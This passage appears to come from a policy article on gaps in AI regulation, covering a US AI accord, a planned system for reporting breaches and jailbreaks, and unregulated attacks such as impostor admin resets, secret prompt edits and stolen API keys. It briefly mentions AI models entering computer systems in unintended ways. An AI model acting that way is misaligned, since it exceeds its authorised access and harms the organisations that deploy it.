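The accord's controls mainly concern what models do, such as entering computer systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord prescribes no single testing method. An auditor could therefore approve a company's model monitoring without making a test call to its help desk. The administration's AI task force plans a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. The system could cover some attacks on administrative channels, depending on how the task force defines a breach.

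For now, many such attacks fall outside all five sets of rules. The rules would usually not require a report of an impostor resetting an administrator's account, a secret prompt edit or a large bill run up on a stolen key, unless it led to much more serious harm. Ordinary data-breach laws apply when personal information leaks, which is why Meta had to notify state officials about the Instagram thefts. Customer contracts may add other duties. The developer rules generally don't cover a business that only deploys another company's model, and they may not cover a small developer.

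A company can close much of this gap itself by extending the audit to a sample of help-desk calls, the list of live keys, contractors' accounts and every use of emergency access. It can also require staff to tell an independent director within 72 hours whenever someone wrongly gains an administrator's powers, even if no law requires a report.
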